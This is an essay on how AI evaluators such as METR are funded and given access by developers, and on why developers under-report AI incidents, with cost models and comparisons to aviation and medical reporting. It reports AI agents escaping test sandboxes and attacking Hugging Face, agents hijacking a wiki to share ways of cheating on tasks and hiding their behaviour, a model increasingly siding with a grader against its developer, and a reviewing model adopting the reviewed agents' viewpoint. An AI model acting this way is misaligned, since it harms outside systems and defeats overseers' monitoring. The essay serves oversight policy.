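If Bass were right about the funding, METR would have far more to lose from a donor ending its grant than from a fall in Anthropic's value. Suppose a foundation holds $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares, spends 5% of their value each year, and gives 1% of that spending, or $3.85 million, to METR. A harsh report that cut Anthropic's value by 2% would cost the foundation $154 million but reduce METR's grant by only $77,000 a year. If the foundation reacted by ending the grant, METR would lose the full $3.85 million a year. Protos reports no case of a donor ending a grant in response to a report or asking METR to change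 a finding.

METR's published work gives some evidence against a crude bias. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50%, so the survey could not show that the chance was small. Anthropic also went back to five employees whose first answers had implied a higher risk, and one of them never directly answered the question.

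METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and the lack of any credible sign of such automation during months of public use. METR set out its reasons, so others can check whether it was too lenient in accepting Anthropic's conclusion. An evaluator trying to protect Anthropic's share price would have been unlikely to publish the criticism. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not. Under the access agreement of October 2026, METR no longer needs approval to publish, although Anthropic can still require limited redactions.

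The clearest evidence of pressure on METR's findings concerns access to developers rather than donations. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with them affected some decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. New donors would not remove that pressure, because METR would still need good relations with the developers.

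Donations would not change METR's social ties to AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with ties as close as some of these. That is a reasonable standard for choosing who works on a particular assessment, and METR could apply it without changing its funding.

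The best test for bias would be to compare METR's verdicts on Anthropic with its verdicts on developers in which its donors own no shares. METR has made this difficult, because in the Frontier Risk Report it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A second evaluator with different donors could repeat some of the assessments instead.

Evaluators can also have investments. Epoch AI puts part of its funds into semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that these will gain most when its work matters most. If the portfolio includes Google's parent company, Alphabet, Epoch owns part of a business that has paid it to evaluate models, and it would fail Anthropic's criterion that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. Epoch could avoid the problem by not investing in developers whose models it tests. Donors' investments are harder to restrict, but evaluators could publish the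 size of each large gift and ask the donor to declare any stake in a company under assessment.

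## Free model access, computing power and staff from AI developers

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it acknowledges using "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. Brundage's nonprofit, AVERI, similarly refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, according to MINT Research, but accepts credits for using models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These are in-kind contributions, meaning support given as model access, computing power, office space or staff time instead of money. More cash could replace some of these contributions, but not all of them.

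### What money can and cannot buy

| Support | Only the developer can supply | Money could buy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Unreleased models, versions saved during training, models with safeguards switched off | Released models, often through a cloud company |
| Tokens and computing power | Tokens for unreleased models | Tokens for released models; rented chips to run open ones |
| Information | Internal documents, usage logs, training data | News reports and conversations that users have posted |
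| Staff time | Interviews with the people who built the model | Engineers and specialists with general skills |
| Workplace | A desk and a login inside the developer's systems | Ordinary offices and laptops |

Versions of a model saved during training can let researchers measure changes that they couldn't measure by testing only the finished model. MINT Research describes an experiment in which Apollo Research studied several such versions of OpenAI's o3 after training them further. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an early version sided with the automated grader against its developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a late version did so 87% of the time.

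Documents and interviews matter most for assessing how a company behaves. METR (2025) used unredacted internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees to review Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that a model sabotages its developer's work. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and a second three-week exercise took place at OpenAI. METR lists new vulnerabilities from both.

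Some evidence can be gathered without developers' help. Bollinger and colleagues propose watching for unexpected network connections and collecting conversations that users have made public. Cloud companies can also see traffic between AI agents and the models that run them, so they could supply some of what developers withhold. But Bollinger and colleagues accept that monitors cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public evidence alone, because the most informative records are private.

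### Three values for the same tokens

Suppose an evaluator has $10 million in cash and in a year uses 500 billion free tokens from the company it tests. At a list price of $10 per million, the tokens are worth $5 million, so the company provides a third of the evaluator's $15 million in total resources.

The developer gives up much less than $5 million if it has idle chips. If serving a million tokens costs it $2, the gift costs it $1 million. When its chips are fully booked, each free token displaces one a customer would have bought, so the cost rises towards the selling price.

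The evaluator's replacement cost is also different. Suppose it uses 200 billion tokens to test the developer's own model, for which it would have to pay the full $2 million. It uses the other 300 billion for tasks such as searching transcripts. A cheaper model could do those tasks for $1 per million tokens but would need twice as many tokens, so they would cost $0.6 million, bringing the total to $2.6 million.

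| Basis | Value of the tokens | Share of the evaluator's resources |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $5 million | 33% |
| Developer's cost | $1 million | 9% |
| Evaluator's replacement cost | $2.6 million | 21% |

Token prices are a poor guide to replacement cost because models differ in how many tokens they need. The Signal, a daily AI newsletter, reported in August 2026 that a million output tokens cost $30 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $15 from the Chinese model Kimi K3. But when the company AlphaSense gave both models 246 financial tasks, Sol cost about 13% less in total.

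Replacement cost is the best measure of an evaluator's dependence on free tokens, because it is the money the evaluator would need if developers stopped providing them. It is also the hardest measure for outsiders to estimate. Evaluators could publish how many tokens they received and for which models, so that readers can estimate the cost themselves.

### When access is worth more than the tokens

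None of the three values covers early access to unreleased models. This access has no list price and may cost the developer almost nothing, but only the developer can provide it. Suppose donors give $6 million of the evaluator's $10 million a year because it can test models before release. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that access by 20 percentage points, the evaluator's expected loss is $1.2 million a year. That is more than the developer spends on the free tokens, and the evaluator faces this risk even if the developer neither makes nor intends a threat.

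METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents shows that free credits can matter far less than access to a developer's records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the work used about $400,000 of free credits, little more than a year's cost for one employee at the Institute for Progress's rate. METR could have paid that from donations, but it could not have bought the roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning that OpenAI supplied.

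The investigators also wrote that this dependence affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, because they knew that a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. Paying for the tokens would not have removed that worry. They stand by their conclusions.

Free credits can distort an investigation because they work only on the donor's models. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, some of which also ran on Sol. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that Sol had misled it. With cash, METR could have paid for a second reading by a competitor's model, but only if OpenAI had let it share the confidential transcripts with that competitor. Running an open model on rented chips would avoid that problem, though the model would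 probably be less capable.

Access can also end without a dispute. METR's team tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and then seemed to get no special access for some time, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. When Anthropic restarted external cybersecurity testing after Claude models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, it imposed new security requirements on evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

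Security requirements for evaluators are reasonable. AISI's test system let an agent reach the internet, and METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. However, strict requirements favour large evaluators, which can spread the cost of security over more work. The developer also decides when an evaluator has met the requirements.

### Anthropic's three tiers

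On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It is also encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Reuters describes three tiers of access that Anthropic gives evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require limited redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, which has similar publication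 rights and access close to an employee's.

METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. If METR says a missing passage is important, readers know to trust the report less, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep redactions narrow. However, METR can only object to the removal of information it has seen.

News reports differ on whether METR can see everything relevant. According to Reuters, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the model itself) are off limits. According to an earlier version carried by CNA, Anthropic can redact customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details. The difference matters for architecture because much of evaluators' work relies on reading a model's reasoning. If a new design let a model reason in a form that people cannot read, evaluators would need to know,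 but they might never find out if they were barred from information about architecture.

The first tier has a different weakness. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review, so SecureBio has a reason to please Anthropic even if it receives no money. Anthropic can fairly argue that it should get to know a new evaluator before sharing secrets with it. It could keep that trial period but publish the conditions for moving up a tier and let someone outside the company decide whether an evaluator has met them.

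Anthropic compared METR's position to that of inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. But bank inspectors have more legal protection, and a bank cannot send them home. They can still grow too close to the people around them. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor asked by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to review its supervision, found that its staff often deferred to the banks they oversaw. METR's staff will face similar social pressure, so rotating the six employees would be sensible.

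### The dispute over who controls publication

Anthropic's terms followed weeks of argument. In September Dario Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. One of the two said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

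The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having a developer's staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect secrets, but employees may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and a small evaluation organization that has to keep a separate team for each developer will cover fewer developers.

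Anthropic replied that the claim about control did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it would keep the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. Anthropic thus conceded part of the original complaint, and its reply matches the tiers it announced days later. OpenAI said that it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

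If a developer decides what is confidential, its right to protect confidential information can amount to a veto over publication. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

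According to Stan Ventures' summary of OpenAI's published terms, outside testers may publish after OpenAI has checked their drafts for confidential or risky material. OpenAI pays testers or subsidises their computing, and never ties this support to favourable results. OpenAI's redactions in two METR reports were limited. In the report on GPT-5, they covered details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato, a METR employee, wrote that none of these redactions affected the conclusions. METR's private version of the Hugging Face report contained 100 or more passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let METR quote 30 passages publicly, so METR paraphrased others.

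OpenAI's control over the scope did more to limit that second report. The terms excluded how training had produced the agents' behaviour, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. METR could therefore explain what the agents did in July but not judge whether OpenAI had trained them to cheat or would prevent a repeat. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps.

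In September Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it had restricted the investigators' access to information and to request a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment (Blumenthal, 2026). A senator's questions can embarrass a company into sharing more information, but they come after the evaluators have finished.

### Developers' agreements with governments

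Government institutes also depend on developers' cooperation, since most cannot compel access. In August 2024 the American institute that later became CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a voluntary disclosure published by the OECD, lists the American and British institutes as outside testers alongside METR and Apollo. Government institutes therefore get access to OpenAI's models by agreement, much as nonprofits do.

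The gifts can be worth more than the public money. If OpenAI and Anthropic give Britain's National AI Biosecurity Initiative the full £200 million in credits and access, they will nominally supply 55% of its total, against £165 million from the government. If the £200 million is at list price and providing it costs them a fifth of that, as in the invented example, they will spend £40 million, or about 20% of the combined cost. In either case, ministers who want to impose a rule on the two companies now risk losing a joint project.

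### Making access harder to withdraw

The strongest protection is a right to access that does not depend on what the evaluator last reported. The European Commission can already demand access to a model under the AI Act, but only for itself and the experts it appoints. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also agree to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. However, Charnock and colleagues note that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so a developer could offer very little. Illinois will require developers to let an auditor in every year from 2028, though developers will probably choose the auditor themselves.

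A contract can be more exact than a law. It could specify which versions of a model the evaluator will see, how many days before release and at what speed, and let the developer end access only for a stated security breach. After a serious incident, investigators should also be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, as METR proposes in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic's arrangement with METR settles publication rights in some detail, but the announced terms don't prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

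Buying computing power independently is simpler. In the invented example, a donor or pooled fund could give the evaluator the $2.6 million it would need to replace its free tokens. A pooled fund could also buy tokens in bulk from every developer and share them out, so that no developer would know which evaluator it was supplying. METR and AVERI have not done this, and no AI law covered so far requires it. Independent money would not help with unreleased models unless the developer agreed to sell access to them.

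Google and AVERI have tested a partial technical solution. In the summer of 2026 they ran unused questions from AILuminate, a safety test by the AI consortium MLCommons, on a Gemini model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents from other users and the machine's owner. This kept the questions hidden from Google and the model's inner workings hidden from AVERI. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test the same way with its own private questions. MINT Research reports that the enclave added less than 5% to computing costs, and that most of the expense came from legal agreements and checking code.

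The enclave keeps a developer from training on the questions, but it ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services verified its security. A machine run by a third party would be more convincing. AVERI also sent its results to Google in confidence and published no safety score, so the public learned that the method works but learned nothing about the model.

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and evaluators have partly adopted it. METR disclosed the amount of credits it received for the OpenAI investigation, but gives no total in its general account of free tokens. AVERI names the companies that give it credits. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a reasoning test for AI and accepts donations from AI companies, names all its donors and promises that neither cash nor credits will influence what it tests or when it publishes. Readers can compare a list of donors with the results for those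 donors' models, although they can't verify a promise of this kind.

A ban on vetoes now covers METR's work at Anthropic and would cover any evaluator in the second tier. SecureBio has no such protection. METR also wants private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. A developer that cannot block a report may still delay it by arguing over redactions until the next model is out. To limit such delays, a contract could let the evaluator publish after, say, 30 days, with any disputed passages blacked out.

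Secondments, in which a company lends employees to another organisation, need their own limits. An engineer on loan from a developer might save an evaluator $350,000 a year and know the models better than anyone the evaluator could hire. But the engineer would also see test questions and hear about rivals' weaknesses before returning to the developer. In 2013 a British parliamentary committee criticised the four largest accounting firms for lending staff to the Treasury to help with tax law and then advising clients on how to use it.

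An evaluator could let staff seconded from a developer build general tools but keep them away from private test questions, any assessment of their employer and confidential work on its competitors. Evaluators' staff who work in a developer's offices should stay on the evaluator's payroll and wait a year or two before taking a job with that developer. Anthropic's October terms, as announced, include no such waiting period, and the New York and California laws on frontier developers do not appear to regulate secondments.

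## How under-reporting weakens each way of funding

The developer whose model caused an AI incident initially holds much of the evidence about it. Developers under-report when they fail to disclose an incident or capability, disclose it late, or describe it as less serious than it was. Under-reporting makes a monitor's findings less accurate. The monitor can also eventually lose its funding, because legislators and donors are likely to spend less on a problem that looks small.

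### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a developer discovers that its AI agents have broken into another company's servers. Reporting the break-in will cost it R, which covers lost customers, lawsuits and extra attention from regulators. If it says nothing, there is a chance p that somebody finds out anyway. It would then pay a fine F and suffer a further loss L, because customers, courts and regulators would know that it had hidden the incident. A company that cares only about money reports when

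R < p × (F + L)

Let R be $20 million, F $1 million and L $50 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, concealment costs the company $5.1 million on average, which is $14.9 million less than reporting. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above about 39%.

The fine hardly affects this result. To make reporting pay at a 10% chance of discovery, a legislature would have to raise the fine above $150 million. Lowering R may be easier. If the authority keeps reports confidential, R might fall to $4 million, and reporting would pay even at 10%. But a business choosing between two models would then not learn which one had caused the break-in.

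Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identified two advantages of having people report their own harmful acts. The authority saves the money it would have spent on catching them, and people who report face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. An authority can get both advantages by charging people who report slightly less than the expected penalty for staying silent. In the confidential case above, it could fine a developer that reports up to $1.1 million before silence became cheaper. When R is $20 million, silence is cheaper even without a fine, because R alone is nearly four times the expected cost of concealment.

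Real companies don't fit the model exactly. Some managers will report incidents because they think it is right. A developer also has to guess p and L, and can't report an incident it doesn't know about.

### Reporting duties and fines

California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services since January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers that fail to report face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they do not face this penalty.

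From 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $390 million for a developer with $13 billion in sales.

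The table keeps R at $20 million and L at $50 million, and assumes that each authority would impose its maximum fine.

| Law | Deadline | Maximum fine | Reporting pays above this chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | $1 million per violation | 39% |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 39%, then 38% |
| European Union, general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of turnover ($390 million in the example) | 4.5% |

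Only the European fine is large enough to change the decision of a company this size. But that amount is the maximum, and the Commission must show that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

California's confidentiality rule probably does more than its fine to encourage reporting. According to the law firm Sidley, SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. That protects a developer from press coverage, but the attorney general can still sue.

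All these laws require reports only of what they define as an incident. California's definition covers deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack injured nobody, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running at the time.

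Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms. Nobody is required to combine or publish the reports that the AI Office and national authorities receive.

California's first annual, anonymised report on incidents is not due until January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due then too. Legislators therefore spent 2026 debating changes to the law without an official count of what developers had reported.

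In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) supports the law's approach of letting developers design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims, but warns that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Eight days later, the state proposed wider reporting duties and compulsory independent testing throughout a model's development. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also lists a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The legislature has not yet acted on these recommendations.

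### Late disclosure by AI developers

OpenAI initially failed to notice the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had publicly linked it to its own tests. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. Even if California's law had covered the attack, its 15-day reporting deadline would not have helped. The 15 days start only when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors less carefully has less to report.

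In another case, OpenAI reportedly knew about an incident and kept quiet. From May 2026, its agents took over a German wiki for programmers and used it to share ways of cheating on tasks and hiding their behaviour. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI activity. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carries a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI officials had learned of the takeover weeks earlier.

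OpenAI did not deny that it had known about the activity. It said it had not disclosed it because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. That could be a reason to rank this case below the Hugging Face one, but it is a weak reason not to disclose it, since a repeat of known misbehaviour suggests that earlier fixes had failed. OpenAI soon conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*.

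Reuters also reported a more serious claim from four people, who said that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look into a wider pattern of agent activity and met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation. The sources are unnamed and no documents have come out, so this remains an allegation.

On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour, the earliest from October 2025, along with rules for its own disclosures. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI set no deadline for complex cases, which are likely to include the most serious ones, and it decides which category each case belongs in.

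Other developers have also been slow to report incidents. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped from their tests, and warned that other companies' silence did not mean they had no such incidents. By mid-September, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported incidents, months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. At least some of these incidents had probably happened by July.

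Investigating an incident takes time, so a late disclosure does not prove that a company hid anything. Anthropic missed one of its own incidents in its first search and found it when it looked again. The evidence of concealment is stronger when a developer knew about an incident but disclosed it only after outsiders had published it. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them.

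### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under consumer protection and public nuisance law. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims.

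The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had published a technical report and an independent report, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer had found.

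Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost each defendant only $200,000. But California courts can instead count violations by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A developer considering concealment should therefore worry more about L than about a reporting law's fine.

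The lawsuit may also raise R for other developers. Bonta used the figure OpenAI had given his office to call the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Lawyers at those companies may conclude that candid answers end up in a complaint. Bonta can fairly reply that OpenAI was answering an investigation, not volunteering a report, and that a state could hardly ignore 80 losses of control. A reporting law could ease some of this tension by reducing penalties for companies that report before anyone asks.

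### The OpenAI dismissals

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the main technical contact for the outside investigators from two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research.

In a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked company secrets. He denied leaking any.

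Wang gave a different account. She said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, which she could still do because she had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access from earlier work. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that all three repeatedly broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

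Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. The dismissals and the researchers' roles are undisputed, but the claim that OpenAI was punishing contact with evaluators is based on what two of the dismissed employees say they were told. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against someone it finds inconvenient. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules.

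Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but OpenAI instead signed an agreement with METR in November. In a post on X that CNBC quoted, he added that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones.

That fear can change whether a developer is better off reporting an incident. Suppose 50 employees know about a hidden incident, and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, just enough to make reporting the cheaper choice in the first example. If fear halves each person's chance, the combined chance falls to 22%, and silence becomes much cheaper than reporting.

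### Drugs, medical devices and aircraft

Medical researchers have measured under-reporting for decades. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects in 12 countries, and the median study found that 94% of side effects went unreported. Most of those who failed to report were doctors, who had little to hide. They were busy, or unsure that the drug was to blame, and nobody was likely to notice a missing report. AI users and engineers may stay silent for similar reasons, so removing the motive to conceal would not be enough to fix under-reporting.

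Official counts can mislead when 94% of cases are missing. If doctors reported 12% of side effects instead of 6%, the count would double even if the drugs were no more dangerous than before.

Medical devices had a worse record. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of device problems, and that more serious problems were less likely to reach the regulator. Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals in 1990. Manufacturers already had a legal duty to report, but they do not always do so on time. Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined more than four million manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022 and found that about 71% met the 30-day deadline, while about 9% arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event.

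Aviation offers a better model. In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident and told their airline, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots did not trust the FAA because it could take away their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

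The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA runs it and removes names before sharing any report. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, provided there was no crime or accident and the pilot has had a clean record for the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. For pilots, R is close to zero and reporting brings a direct benefit, which helps explain why the scheme has collected so many reports.

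An AI version of the aviation reporting scheme could protect engineers who report mistakes. It would protect companies less, because there are so few frontier developers that it is hard to keep one anonymous. Even without naming OpenAI, a report of several hundred agents attacking a model-sharing site would identify it immediately. The aviation scheme's reports are also voluntary, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

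AI incident counts can also make companies that disclose problems look less safe than those that don't. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two cases in 2024 but estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 estimate came from only 12 matching entries, and presumably most of it came from those that combined many conversations. One of these drew on OpenAI's own statement about its users, so a rival that published nothing would have looked much safer.

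### How fewer reports can shrink a budget

Suppose an industry has 100 serious incidents every year, and the costs of reporting them are spread evenly from nothing to $20 million. F and L stay at $1 million and $50 million. Every $1 million the monitor spends raises the chance of discovering a hidden incident by one percentage point. The legislature gives the monitor $20 million in the first year, and in each later year $300,000 for every incident that companies reported the year before.

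| Year | Budget | Chance of discovery | Companies report if it costs less than | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.0 million | 20.0% | $10.2 million | 51 |
| 2 | $15.3 million | 15.3% | $7.8 million | 39 |
| 3 | $11.7 million | 11.7% | $6.0 million | 30 |
| 4 | $9.0 million | 9.0% | $4.6 million | 23 |
| 5 | $6.8 million | 6.8% | $3.5 million | 17 |

If the industry is as dangerous in year five as in year one but reports have fallen by two-thirds, a legislator who sees only the reports might credit the monitor with making AI safer.

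The decline depends on how legislators use the figures. If they also counted hidden incidents that the monitor discovered, its budget would level off at about $8.5 million, with 22 reports a year. If they paid $400,000 per report, the budget would slowly grow. A scandal could also reverse the cuts in a single year, but only if it became public.

Events in 2026 fit the first half of this argument, that visible incidents attract money. After the summer's attacks, Britain promised AISI another £120 million and developers began paying for embedded evaluators. Models' abilities were also growing quickly, so the incidents may not have been the only reason for the new funding. The second half is harder to test because California's reporting requirement is less than a year old.

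The simulation by Dave and colleagues doesn't fill this gap because its AI developers never decide whether to hide an incident. It also includes funders, a regulator and the media, but incidents occur at random and every affected group learns of them at once. The researchers were testing whether benchmarks should keep their questions private. Adding a choice about disclosure would be a useful next experiment.

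### Which funding sources depend on reports

Annual appropriations are the most vulnerable to this decline because politicians reconsider them every year and have few numbers to go on besides reported incidents. A five-year grant like Canada's would delay any cut and give the monitor time to find unreported cases. Official secrecy can have the same effect as under-reporting. CAISI may have found serious problems in its tests since June 2026, but voters cannot consider findings it has not published.

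A levy that recovers the monitor's costs is safer, because a year with few reports does not automatically reduce it. Paying companies can still cite the low count to argue for a smaller total. Because the cost is shared, the levy does little to discourage any one company from reporting. If five developers split a $460,000 investigation equally, the one that reported the incident pays $92,000, only about 2% of an R of $4 million.

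Charging a fee for each reported incident would be much worse. In the confidential example, reporting costs $4 million (R) and concealment costs $5.1 million on average, so the company reports. A $2 million fee per report raises the cost of reporting to $6 million, so the company stays silent and the monitor gets neither the fee nor the information. If the monitor charged $2 million only for incidents that companies had hidden, concealment would cost $5.3 million on average and honest companies would pay nothing extra. New York has not yet settled its levy's formula and can still avoid this mistake.

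Developers that hire evaluators directly can under-report by leaving a suspected problem out of the test. Embedded evaluators partly correct this because they are more likely to discover the problem from internal records that nobody else would see.

Missing reports can leave money in a pooled fund unspent. If developers hide the evidence needed to release Kalkar and colleagues' protected reserve, contributors may ask why they are paying for it. The administrator could reduce this risk by accepting evidence from outsiders, such as the wiki researchers, and by spending part of the reserve on checks that don't need evidence to trigger them.

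Donors can give without waiting for a company to report an incident, but they learn about incidents from the news like everyone else. METR raised $71 million in commitments, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. Most of the six months in which METR raised the $71 million came before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot explain most of the increase. If developers did not disclose incidents over the next few years, donors might move to causes that looked more urgent.

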